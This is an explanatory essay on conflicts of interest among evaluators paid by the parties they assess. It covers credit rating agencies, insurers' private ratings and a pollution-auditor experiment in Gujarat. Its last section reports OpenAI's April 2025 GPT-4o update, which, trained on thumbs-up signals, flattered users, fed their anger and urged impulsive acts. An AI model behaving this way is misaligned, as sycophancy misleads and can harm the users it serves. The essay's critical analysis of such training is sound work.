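In May 2010 the US Senate voted for a more radical change, championed by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker. A board made up mostly of investor representatives would have chosen the agency that gave each structured security its first rating. The issuer would still have paid for that rating and could have bought others. But an agency would no longer have gained work by pleasing the issuer, and the issuer could not have avoided a strict agency.

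The proposal was dropped in negotiations with the House of Representatives and replaced by section 939F, which gave the SEC two years to study the idea. The SEC was then to set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate" (Justia, *2020 US Code*, 2020), which left the decision to the SEC. The SEC's file on the study lists letters from both senators and meetings between its officials and S&P.

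The SEC's report, published in December 2012, set out the costs and benefits of three options: an assignment system, changes to the data-sharing programme under Rule 17g-5, and other payment methods that would reward agencies for accuracy. It recommended only that the SEC hold a roundtable to discuss them. The SEC held one in May 2013 and did not go on to write an assignment rule.

Manns blames the impasse on the difficulty of measuring performance. A board would need a benchmark to decide which agencies deserve work, and agencies would then shape their methods to score well on it. They might also copy one another, since an agency that makes the same mistake as its rivals does not fall behind them. Assigning work at random would avoid these problems, but Mandel and Lucas object that it would give agencies little reason to do the work well.

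Defaults among highly rated bonds are so rare that a benchmark based on them would be slow to identify a lax agency. Suppose a lax agency's AAA bonds default at twice S&P's five-year rate of 0.34%, and that defaults are independent. The board would have to follow about 1,200 of that agency's AAA bonds for five years before it could expect the difference to exceed two standard deviations of chance variation. It would need many more in structured finance, where securities tend to fail together. The board could use downgrades or market prices instead, but agencies control downgrades, and their ratings influence prices.

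This is a serious objection to ranking agencies by their results, but a weaker one to taking the choice of agency away from issuers. A board could assign work at random among agencies that met a minimum standard, and remove those that clearly failed. That would give agencies only a modest reason to excel, but the existing system gives them a reason to be lenient. Manns prefers other remedies, such as breaking up the largest agencies and making it easier to sue agencies for gross negligence, with a cap on damages.

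### How S&P won back a market

Soon after Congress shelved the Franken-Wicker proposal, S&P abruptly lost an entire line of business in commercial mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds backed by loans on commercial property such as offices, shopping malls and hotels. About a third of the market consists of "fusion" deals, which combine a few large loans with many small ones. An important input to their ratings is the debt-service coverage ratio, which compares a property's income with its loan payments.

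In December 2010 S&P changed how it calculated this ratio for fusion deals. It used the new method for its ratings but kept publishing figures from the old one in its reports to investors. In July 2011, after questions from investors, S&P noticed the inconsistency and withdrew its preliminary ratings from a deal that was about to close. The deal collapsed, which angered issuers and investors, and nobody hired S&P to rate a fusion deal for more than a year.

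Baghai and Becker (2020), in *Reputations and credit ratings*, used this episode to study how an agency tries to recover. Many of these securities are rated by several agencies, so Baghai and Becker could compare S&P's rating of a tranche with its rivals' ratings of the same one. After the shutout, S&P eased its standards relative to its rivals and regained part of its lost business. An earlier version, Baghai and Becker (2016), *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, reports that S&P's ratings were 0.1 to 0.3 notches higher than those of Moody's and Fitch.

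The difference was larger for big deals and for issuers that sold many securities, whose business was worth the most. There was no such change in other kinds of commercial mortgage securities, where S&P had not lost its place in the market. This pattern makes it less likely that S&P had simply decided its old standards were needlessly strict. The study shows that S&P became more generous, but not how much risk investors took on, because it does not test whether the higher ratings led to more defaults.

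S&P's reputation was already damaged, and it had little business left in that market to protect. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, an agency with less business to protect is more tempted to inflate its ratings. Agencies' defenders usually argue that the fear of losing their reputation keeps them honest, and that argument was weaker here. Issuers also decided when S&P could return, and a reputation for strictness would not have helped it with them.

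The SEC brought cases over both the 2011 reports and S&P's attempt to return in 2012, and S&P settled them in January 2015. According to the SEC, S&P had published misleading research to make its new criteria look conservative. S&P paid the SEC more than $58 million and agreed not to rate fusion deals for a year. The penalty was much smaller than the $1.375 billion settlement a few weeks later, but it came much sooner after the misconduct and shut S&P out of the same market again.

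New agencies also need to win business and have little reputation to protect. Several began rating structured securities after the crisis, and Baghai and Becker describe a commercial mortgage market with seven or eight competitors. Flynn and Ghent (2018) found in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* that these entrants gave higher ratings than the established agencies.

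## Private ratings bought by US life insurers

Smaller agencies also rate private debt for American life insurers. They issue private letter ratings, which only the issuer and selected investors see. An insurer can use these to set its required capital, just as it can use published ratings. Most private letter ratings come from Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), DBRS Morningstar and Egan-Jones. The three largest agencies rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while specialised agencies went from about 2,000 to about 7,000, according to International Monetary Fund figures reported by Institutional Investor.

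A rating can be private for innocent reasons. The borrower may not want outsiders to read about its finances, and a bond with only a few holders hardly needs a published grade. But the insurer, which often pays for the rating, also gains if the rating is too high, because a higher rating frees capital that the insurer can pay out to its owners or use to grow. If the bonds then default and the insurer runs short of money, its policyholders may lose too.

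### How a letter grade sets an insurer's capital

An insurer calculates the capital it needs for a bond by multiplying the bond's book value by a percentage that depends on the rating. The percentages come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their rules. For most rated bonds, the NAIC automatically converts the agency's rating into one of its own categories, without its analysts examining the bond.

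Until 2021 there were only six categories, including the broad ones in Fazeli's study of Egan-Jones. Insurers therefore had a reason to buy the riskiest bonds in each, which paid more interest and needed no more capital. The NAIC proposed a finer scale in 2017 and applied it from the end of 2021, with 20 categories that follow the agencies' notches. Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, and Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, give these examples of the charges:

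| Rating | Old charge | New charge |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.39% | 0.16% |
| A− | 0.39% | 1.02% |
| BB+ | 4.46% | 3.15% |
| BB− | 4.46% | 6.02% |

Suppose an insurer holds $100 million of a bond that should be rated BB−, and an agency rates it BB+. The two extra notches save the insurer $2.87 million of capital under the new scale, compared with nothing under the old one. The reform reduced the reward for crossing the old boundaries, such as the one between BB+ and BBB−, but it added a reward for each notch between those boundaries.

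The finer scale seems to have worked as intended for public bonds. Gschossmann and colleagues cite research by Weinlich, who found that insurers became less inclined to pick the highest-yielding bonds in each category. But the new rules treated private ratings the same as public ones, so an insurer could also lower its charges by finding a more generous rating.

### The insurers with the most to gain

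Life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew about tenfold from 2018 to 2025, reaching $478 billion, or 8% of their general account assets. Drexler and Polacek tested whether insurers wanted confidentiality or lower charges. If they wanted only confidentiality, the reform should not have changed which insurers used private ratings.

They took the bonds each insurer held at the end of 2017 and calculated how much its charges would rise under the new scale. Among large insurers, the average charge rose by 0.17 percentage points in the least affected tenth and by 0.37 in the most affected tenth. The more the reform raised a large insurer's charges, the more it turned to private ratings, and this pattern was already visible in 2018. By 2021, each extra percentage point of charges was associated with an extra 11 percentage points of assets in privately rated bonds, so the 0.2-point gap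 between those two groups corresponds to about 2% of assets. Small insurers showed no clear response.

Gschossmann and colleagues found the same link in a separate analysis and checked whether the affected insurers simply wanted more private lending. Most privately rated bonds are private placements, which the issuer sells directly to a few investors, but some private placements have public ratings and some publicly sold bonds have private ones. The affected insurers bought more privately rated bonds, whichever way the issuer had sold them, but did not buy more private placements with public ratings. This is good evidence that the private rating itself attracted them.

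The studies disagree about the timing of the reform's effect. Gschossmann and colleagues find that it was still growing at the end of 2024, whereas Drexler and Polacek find that it peaked in 2021 and disappeared by 2025. Either way, the reform explains only a small part of the boom. Gschossmann and colleagues estimate that it created $33.3 billion of extra demand for privately placed, privately rated debt, about 8% of the privately rated bonds that life insurers held at the end of 2024. Insurers owned by private equity firms used private ratings more regardless of the reform, and some traditional insurers also used them heavily. The reform is more useful as evidence about insurers' motives than as an explanation of the growth.

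### Default risk and the difficulty of selling

Privately rated bonds bought by insurers yielded on average 126 basis points more than publicly rated bonds with the same grade and similar terms. That is about the difference between public bonds rated A− and BBB−, which are three notches apart. Rating inflation does not account for the whole premium, because investors also demand more interest on a bond that is hard to sell, and a credit rating is not meant to measure that.

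Drexler and Polacek separate the two risks by looking at what happened to the bonds later. For default risk, they counted how many of the bonds that insurers bought between 2020 and 2024 had fallen by 2025 to the NAIC's lowest category, which corresponds to a rating of CC or worse. The share was 0.5 percentage points higher for privately rated bonds than for publicly rated ones with the same grade and similar features. In S&P's records, 0.51% of BBB companies and 1.17% of BBB− companies default within three years, so the difference is equivalent to about one notch.

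The excess appeared only in the higher-rated half of the sample, roughly BBB+ or better, where it was 1.3 percentage points, which Drexler and Polacek equate to three notches. The raw figures have the same pattern. Investment-grade bonds with private ratings defaulted at 0.43% a year and those with public ratings at 0.09%, while the rates for speculative-grade bonds were almost the same in both groups.

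To measure how hard the bonds were to sell, they used about 160,000 sales by insurers and estimated how much the yield had to rise to attract a buyer as the insurer sold a larger share of the issue. They controlled for the bond's original price, its latest rating and any losses the insurer had already recorded, so that a fall in credit quality would not be mistaken for a lack of buyers. For a sale of everything that insurers held of an issue, the yield rose by 36 basis points more if the rating was private. Private ratings also added a further 11 basis points regardless of the size of the sale, although this difference could be due to chance.

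These add up to 47 basis points. One notch of extra default risk, from BBB to BBB−, is worth about 57. That leaves about 20 of the 126 basis points unexplained, which is a reasonable fit for such a rough calculation. Treating the full premium as compensation for hidden default risk would overestimate rating inflation by about a factor of two.

The default figures are weaker evidence. Only 34 investment-grade bonds with private ratings defaulted, and the one-notch result for the whole sample has borderline statistical significance. But the default count may miss some failures. A bond's NAIC category normally follows its rating, so an agency that is slow to downgrade a failing bond also delays its appearance among the defaults. The yield premium also varies a great deal. It was 222 basis points for publicly sold corporate bonds but only 59 for privately placed ones, which made up about half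 of the privately rated sample.

Insurers seem to have recognized the bonds' real risk, unlike a user who is deceived by a pleasing answer and rewards it. When Drexler and Polacek compared bonds with the same yield instead of the same rating, the difference in defaults almost vanished. Buyers had demanded enough interest to compensate for the real risk, as they had with the overrated corporate bonds that Kronlund studied, but the capital rules did not take that risk into account.

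Gschossmann and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing bonds from the same issuer in the same quarter. Privately rated bonds carried capital charges 1.9 percentage points lower than publicly rated ones. Some privately rated bonds may deserve a better grade than the issuer's other debt, since 42% of privately rated bonds by value are secured by collateral, compared with 25% of publicly rated ones. The comparison controls for collateral and other terms, but perhaps not for every protection in a private contract. Charges also fell when the same bond moved from a public rating to a private one, which differences between bonds cannot explain.

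According to the ratings, the insurers most affected by the reform had made their portfolios safer. About half of that improvement disappears when Gschossmann and colleagues correct for inflation in the ratings.

### The Columbia study and Kroll's reply

Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School studied more than $4 trillion of insurers' assets in *Rating Without Market Discipline*, which drew wide attention in June 2026. According to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*, privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade. The researchers estimated that private ratings were inflated by two to three notches, and that insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital if those ratings matched the assets' performance. Institutional Investor reported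 that privately rated bonds were downgraded less often than public ones, despite their higher losses.

Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) replied for KBRA within days. KBRA has a commercial interest, because a private rating is worth less to an insurer if regulators stop accepting it at face value. The reply discloses in its small print that issuers, insurers and underwriters pay for KBRA's ratings. Its objections still deserve an answer, and several are right.

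It objects that the study's "credit losses" are the wrong measure because they are impairments, which an insurer records in its accounts when it no longer expects to recover the full cost of a bond. It is true that an impairment can come before a default, and that a default can occur without an impairment in the same period, but Drexler and Polacek counted something much closer to defaults and also found an excess. Insurers may also have more freedom to postpone an impairment on a bond with no market price, so the study may understate the losses on private debt.

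KBRA also objects that the study counts a one-dollar impairment the same as one of several million dollars, and that impairments are rare. Both points are fair. The loss rate on privately rated assets was below 1%, so most of these bonds were sound even at double the risk. However, the data come from fairly good years for borrowers, and pre-2008 mortgage securities also looked sound in good years.

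The reply points out that nobody observed a difference of two or three notches. The researchers worked out how the impairment rate rises as public ratings fall, then found the public grade that matched the losses on private bonds. The result depends on a small number of impairments and on a stable relationship between grades and losses. Drexler and Polacek's conversion into notches has the same weakness.

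The objection to the capital estimate is more serious. The researchers calculated the estimate by lowering every private rating two notches, although their clearest evidence came from speculative-grade bonds, which KBRA puts at about 10% of the privately rated total. Drexler and Polacek found the reverse, with excess defaults among the safer bonds but not the riskier ones. Both studies found private ratings too high on average, but they differ on which ones. This affects the estimate because a notch near BB changes required capital far more than a notch near AA. I would not put much weight on any particular dollar figure until someone explains why the findings differ.

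The study also used data from the firm Revelio Labs to compare the agencies' staff, and suggested that the agencies most active in private ratings had less experienced analysts. KBRA answers that years in a job and education level are poor measures of analytical skill, and that the older agencies had many experienced analysts before 2008. The study does not connect these staff differences to the accuracy of any rating, so the comparison adds little.

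KBRA also notes that the data do not identify which agency rated each bond. The study therefore cannot show that KBRA's own ratings were inflated, and a careful agency could be blamed for a lax one's ratings. KBRA's last main objection is to the study's explanation that private ratings are lenient because outsiders cannot check them. KBRA says this explanation relies on a very small sample of bonds with both kinds of rating. If so, the cause is uncertain, but this does not change the difference in losses.

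Finally, KBRA puts the study's estimate at about $4 billion, or 0.5% of the industry's capital, and argues that this is trivial. But an industry average is a poor guide to the insurers most at risk. Gschossmann and colleagues found six insurers with private ratings on more than half of their bonds by value, and nine more with private ratings on 30% to 50%.

KBRA (2026) says that it applies the same methods to public and private ratings, and that its annual study of both shows they are stable. Stability is weak evidence of accuracy, because the agency decides when to downgrade. KBRA also says its other research shows consistent performance, but outsiders cannot easily check this because private ratings are confidential.

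### The regulators' comparison of 109 securities

NAIC analysts rated 109 securities before insurers obtained private ratings for them, and the private ratings were three notches higher on average. According to Gschossmann and colleagues, the gap was wider for smaller rating agencies. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reported the analysts' warning that insurers could hold too little capital if they relied on private ratings without adjusting them.

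Rating agencies and the industry objected, and the NAIC withdrew the report in May 2025. It said the report needed "further editorial work", and by June 2026 it had not published a new version.

The comparison doesn't require inferring notches from losses, but it has a selection problem. An insurer that is happy with the staff's rating has little reason to pay for another, so the 109 securities probably include many that the staff had rated harshly. Private ratings of those securities would be higher on average even if the agencies were honest. In the earlier example of rating shopping, two honest ratings whose errors had a standard deviation of one notch differed by 1.13 notches on average. If insurers used the private rating only when it was the higher of the two, honest raters' errors would need a standard deviation of about 2.7 notches to produce a three-notch gap, which is a lot of disagreement.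 Selection probably explains part of the gap, and the true inflation across all private ratings is probably smaller than three notches.

In the Columbia study, upgrades were more than four times as common as downgrades when bonds moved from the NAIC's own rating to a private one. The same caution applies to this figure, because insurers choose which bonds to move.

### A power to challenge ratings

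The NAIC has gradually tightened its rules for private ratings. Since 2022 it has required insurers to supply a report explaining each rating, though it did not enforce this at first. An insurer without a report may have to treat the bond as if it were rated CCC, with a capital charge of 23.8%. The NAIC has also given itself a way to challenge a rating that looks unreasonable.

The NAIC had that power on paper in January 2026 but could not use it until that summer. Drexler and Polacek give 1 January 2026 as the start date, which was the plan when an NAIC committee approved the procedure in August 2024. Mondaq's *NAIC Committee Adopts New Procedures Allowing Discretion on Rated Securities* warned that the date could change, and KBRA wrote in June 2026 that the NAIC had delayed it. According to the NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force August 13, 2026, Minutes* (2026), the NAIC adopted the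 power on 19 November 2024 but had to build the technology before using it, and the basic functions are "now operational".

The delay weakens one of Drexler and Polacek's suggested explanations, that the challenge process helped end the link between the reform and private ratings by 2025. The process was not yet working, so it could have helped only if insurers were acting in anticipation of it.

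*How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) describes the procedure for challenging a rating. A regulator or a member of the NAIC's valuation staff flags a rating, and a staff committee decides whether it appears unreasonable. If it does, the staff ask the insurers that hold the bond for information, analyse it and assign their own grade. They can ask for the rating's removal only if it differs from theirs by at least three notches. A group of state regulators then hears from the insurer, and from the rating agency if the insurer wishes, before voting.

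A three-notch threshold is high, given that estimates of average inflation range from one notch to three. An agency could almost halve the capital charge on a BB− bond by rating it BB+, and still stay below the threshold. Even when regulators remove a rating, the insurer may use another agency's rating if the bond has one, so rating shopping remains possible. Sonnichsen and colleagues say that regulators expect to use the power very rarely, for the most egregious cases.

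A systematic bias of a notch or two calls for a test of the agency, and the NAIC is working on one. Currently, an agency needs only official SEC status to apply to have its ratings count. In May 2026 the NAIC published a draft framework for assessing agencies, which could lead it to bar those with persistent problems. In August it sent the draft back for revision after comments from the industry. In September it defended its supervision of insurers' private credit to Senator Elizabeth Warren, as Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) reports.

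The agencies disagree about what the framework should test. KBRA wants it to focus on how agencies govern themselves, and warns against pushing independent opinions to converge. Fitch, which has a small share of the private market, suggests comparing each agency's three-year default rates with a benchmark for each grade, as European and British bank supervisors do. That would test accuracy directly but slowly, because investment-grade bonds rarely default. Yields would give a much earlier warning, and the rules for challenging a single rating already let the staff consider them. Fitch objects that market prices reflect much besides credit risk. Drexler and Polacek's sales data support that objection, so a regulator using yields would first have to subtract the part that compensates investors for holding bonds they cannot easily sell.

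## An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Issuers choose which agency to hire and insurers choose which bonds to have rated privately, so anyone studying ratings has to separate the effect of payment from the effect of those choices. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that avoided this problem, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors, as issuers do with rating agencies. The experiment ended that arrangement for about half of the plants, chosen at random.

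### Readings just below the limit

Gujarat's pollution audits began after farmers sued the state in 1995 for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a grant-maker that helped fund the experiment. The Gujarat High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to send a yearly audit to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB). An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases.

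The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for false reports, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But rotation does little to discourage leniency if the auditor's next client also wants a lenient auditor.

Plants in the study reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

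Duflo and colleagues tested the reports with back-checks, in which independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements. For particulate matter (soot and dust), auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the legal limit, while the back-checks put 59% over it. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit:

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
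|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their auditors | 73% | 19% |
| Plants in the new system | 39% | 14% |

Plants cleaning up just enough to comply could also produce a cluster like this, but then the back-checks should have shown it too. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. It seems that some auditors wrote down a number just below the limit, which was cheaper than measuring and unlikely to attract attention. Their reports were therefore unreliable even for plants that met the limit.

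Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the engineers would come, so they could have run their pollution controls harder on audit days. That might explain some of the low readings, but not why so many readings fell in the same narrow band.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists randomly put 233 of them under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old ones.

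Each treated plant had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported. This was enough to pay for the measurements and leave a modest profit. The plant could no longer dismiss a strict auditor, and the auditor could not get a higher fee by threatening a bad report.

Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges were certified to audit only a more polluting class of plants, so they did not compete for the auditors' clients. In 2009 the auditors knew about these checks, but nobody had specified a penalty for failing them.

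In 2010 the fee also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same. The accuracy score averaged the differences across pollutants, so a reading that was too high could offset one that was too low, and consistent bias was penalised more than carelessness.

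### More honest reports and less pollution

Across all pollutants at the untreated plants, auditors reported readings as within the limit about 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did. The new rules reduced this excess by 23 points, or about 80%. About a quarter of that reduction came from back-checks finding more readings within the limit at treated plants, rather than from auditors reporting more violations. Those plants may have been cleaner, but the researchers did not choose the untreated plants for back-checking entirely at random, so the two groups may also have differed from the start. The auditors' reports do not have this problem, and in 13,170 readings over the two years, auditors reported compliance 15 points less often at treated plants.

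Pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at treated plants than at untreated ones in a survey about six months after the last audits. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty untreated plants account for part of the overall difference, which drops to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

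The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The GPCB issued a closure warning or cut off utilities for less than 10% of readings just over the limit, but for more than 70% of those over ten times the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, though the cost figure includes only part of what plants spent on cleaning up.

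### The same auditors under both systems

Auditors could volunteer for the new system, so it might have attracted the more honest ones. Duflo and colleagues checked for this using the firms that audited both treated and untreated plants in the same year, which were 9 of the 42 firms in 2009 and 15 of the 34 in 2010. They compared each firm's reports on treated plants with its own reports on untreated plants. The same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at treated plants, slightly more than the 15-point difference between all treated and untreated plants.

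Differences in character between firms cannot explain this, because the same firms audited both kinds of plant. Their higher income cannot explain it either, since they could have spent the money on better work at both. The firms knew how to measure pollution and did so more honestly where they were rewarded for honesty. This suggests that replacing dishonest auditors would have achieved little if the new ones had worked under the old rules.

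The comparison has two weaknesses. An audit firm with several teams could have sent the more careful ones to treated plants. Also, when the economists compared each firm's readings with back-checks of the same plants, the improvement was 0.15 standard deviations, and a difference at least that large had a 12% probability of arising by chance. That test used about a twelfth as many readings, so it may have been too small to detect a real improvement.

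### Which of the changes mattered?

Every treated plant got all of the changes, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a proposal for auditing AI systems, therefore overstates the evidence when it credits the improvement to pooled payment alone.

The effect of the bonus is the easiest to separate, because the bonus began a year after the other changes. Auditors reported more pollution at treated plants from the start of 2009, so the other changes had an effect without it. The reported readings then drifted down during the year and jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Duflo and colleagues attribute the drift to plants cleaning up and the jump to the bonus. But the auditors were also assigned new plants in 2010 and had just seen how their 2009 accuracy scored under the bonus formula, which may have improved their reports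 too. Some of the drift could also have come from auditors becoming lenient again when nobody was punished for it.

Weaker evidence suggests that back-checks work even when the plant still chooses and pays its auditor. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers began checking untreated plants without telling the auditors in advance. Audit firms whose work had recently been checked in this way then reported more accurately at other untreated plants, presumably because they realised that more checks might follow.

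The higher fee probably did little by itself. Proper measurement cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than taking no readings, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. The increase made honest work affordable, but an auditor could have kept the extra money and continued to invent numbers.

The closest test of random assignment alone comes from Italian towns. Until 2011 mayors chose the auditors of their towns' budgets, and then the government began assigning auditors at random. Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement* explains that each town switched only when its auditor's term expired, so towns still under the old system could serve as a comparison. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found lasting improvements in towns' budget surpluses and debt repayments. The gains were largest where mayors were most likely to have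 captured their auditors. They were also larger when the new auditor had more expertise, so random assignment may have a drawback if it replaces someone who knows the subject well. Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, which can improve for reasons other than more truthful audits, but her result makes it likely that assignment also mattered in Gujarat.

In the earlier formula for an evaluator's best bias, *s*/(*d*·*c*), random assignment and pooled payment reduce *s*, the weight on the assessed party's approval. Back-checks raise *d*, the chance of detection, and the bonus raises *c*, the penalty for error. The formula leaves out the cost of doing the work. If *s* were zero, it would predict no bias even without back-checks, but an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no back-checks could still save money by not measuring, despite having no reason to flatter the plant. In Gujarat, the back-checks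 and the bonus gave auditors a reason to do the work properly.

### Why a rating is harder to check

Half of the back-checks at treated plants took place within ten days of the audit. The engineers measured the same pollutants at the same place, using the same methods as the auditor. Emissions vary from day to day, so a single discrepancy proves little, but an auditor whose readings are repeatedly lower than the engineers' is easy to identify within a season.

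By contrast, defaults can take years to expose a lax rating agency. A second opinion on a bond is available much sooner, but it is also a forecast and may be wrong for the same reasons as the first. A rating agency could therefore adopt random assignment and fixed fees more easily than back-checks as informative as Gujarat's.

The experiment was also short, and the researchers ran the assignment themselves with money they had raised. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the engineers might start colluding with the auditors. They also suggest longer assignments for financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's accounts. Plants had a reason to clean up only because the regulator punished the worst offenders, so where there are no such penalties, more truthful audits might not reduce pollution.

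*Illustrating the obvious* (2015), a blog post about the experiment, argues that nobody needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors are more honest than ones the factory hires. The direction of the result was predictable, but its size was not, and bond markets still let issuers choose their rating agencies even though the effect is predictable. The post's more serious objection is that an understaffed state probably could not assign the auditors, check their work, read all the reports and pursue every violation once the researchers had left.

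### What Gujarat kept

The GPCB's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but needed the High Court's permission and did not start using them until January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to. Plants still pay for the audits, but at a fixed price. This arrangement resembles the US Senate's proposal to have a board assign rating agencies.

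The back-checks did not last. In January 2015, EPIC India, a research centre that works with the economists, announced that the new guidelines required someone to double-check auditors' work. In August 2019, 3ie reported that GPCB officials were still only reading the audit reports and nobody was repeating measurements at the plants. The officials gave no reason. 3ie suspects a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

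Staffing was certainly a problem. CAG's *Other important issues*, a 2022 chapter by India's national audit office, says that the state abolished 223 of the GPCB's 728 posts in 2018, although its workload had grown several times over. The office examined audit reports on 26 industrial units from 2017 to 2019. Only six estimated total air pollution, and five of those did so incorrectly. Some readings did not match the GPCB's own inspections, and the public could not see the reports. The office concluded that the scheme's purpose was "defeated". It did not repeat any measurements or say whether the mismatched readings were too low, so its findings do not show whether false reports of compliance had returned. But the GPCB had not asked the auditors about the missing figures, which suggests that they risked little by doing careless work.

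Gujarat has since found a way to depend less on auditors. Many plants now have sensors in their chimneys that continuously send readings to the regulator. J-PAL reports that plants in Surat cut their particulate emissions by 20% to 30% when they joined a market for pollution permits based on these readings.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the audit reform but had changed nothing by 2019, and neither already had independent auditors to reassign. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental audits. The rules require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. An agency must monitor the auditors' performance, but its listed duties do not include repeating their measurements. The rules also allow auditors to take on audits assigned by a project's owner, with no explanation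 of how this fits with random assignment.

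## Two assistants trained on their users' reactions

Auditors in Gujarat became more honest once the plants they audited no longer controlled their pay. Two AI developers have done the opposite, giving users' reactions more weight in an assistant's training. OpenAI did this in a ChatGPT update that it withdrew within days. Meta did it in an experiment with three versions of its assistant that differed only in how much weight those reactions had.

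### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and GPT-4o was the default model. OpenAI rolled out a new version of it on 24 and 25 April. Users quickly complained of sycophancy, meaning that ChatGPT flattered them or agreed with them when there was reason to doubt them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

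OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledges worse faults than empty praise. The new version also encouraged users' anger, reinforced their negative emotions and urged them to act on impulse. To limit the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

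OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not explain what the main signal was or how much weight the new one had.

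OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' approval before the April update. Excerpts from the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* describe an earlier method that staff called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this method hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. But users liked the model, so engineers kept using such signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

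This history helps explain why the rollback only partly solved the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just written that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. Public complaints had led OpenAI to remove the most conspicuous flattery within four days, but GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

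### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI had checked the update before release with fixed sets of questions, safety tests, a trial on a small number of users, and hands-on testing by its own experts. The model did well on the fixed questions, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general conversation. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that the rival developer Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm caused by malicious users, and were poorly suited to catching an assistant that harms a well-meaning user by agreeing with them.

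The trial on users was an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. Engineers had made many candidates for the update and narrowed them to a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in the test preferred the answers from one of these, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day.

This result was weak evidence that HH was a better adviser. OpenAI judged the trial by thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. It had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up, so success on that measure mainly showed that the training had worked. A rating agency would learn as little if it loosened its standards to please issuers and then asked issuers whether its ratings had improved. The back-checks in Gujarat avoided this problem by measuring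 the pollution again.

A/B testing can also lead to more flattery, even when the training uses no user reactions. Suppose three candidate models differ by chance in how much they flatter, and users prefer the most flattering one. If the developer releases that model, it will on average be 0.85 standard deviations more flattering than a typical candidate. An issuer that publishes the highest of three honest ratings gets the same average excess.

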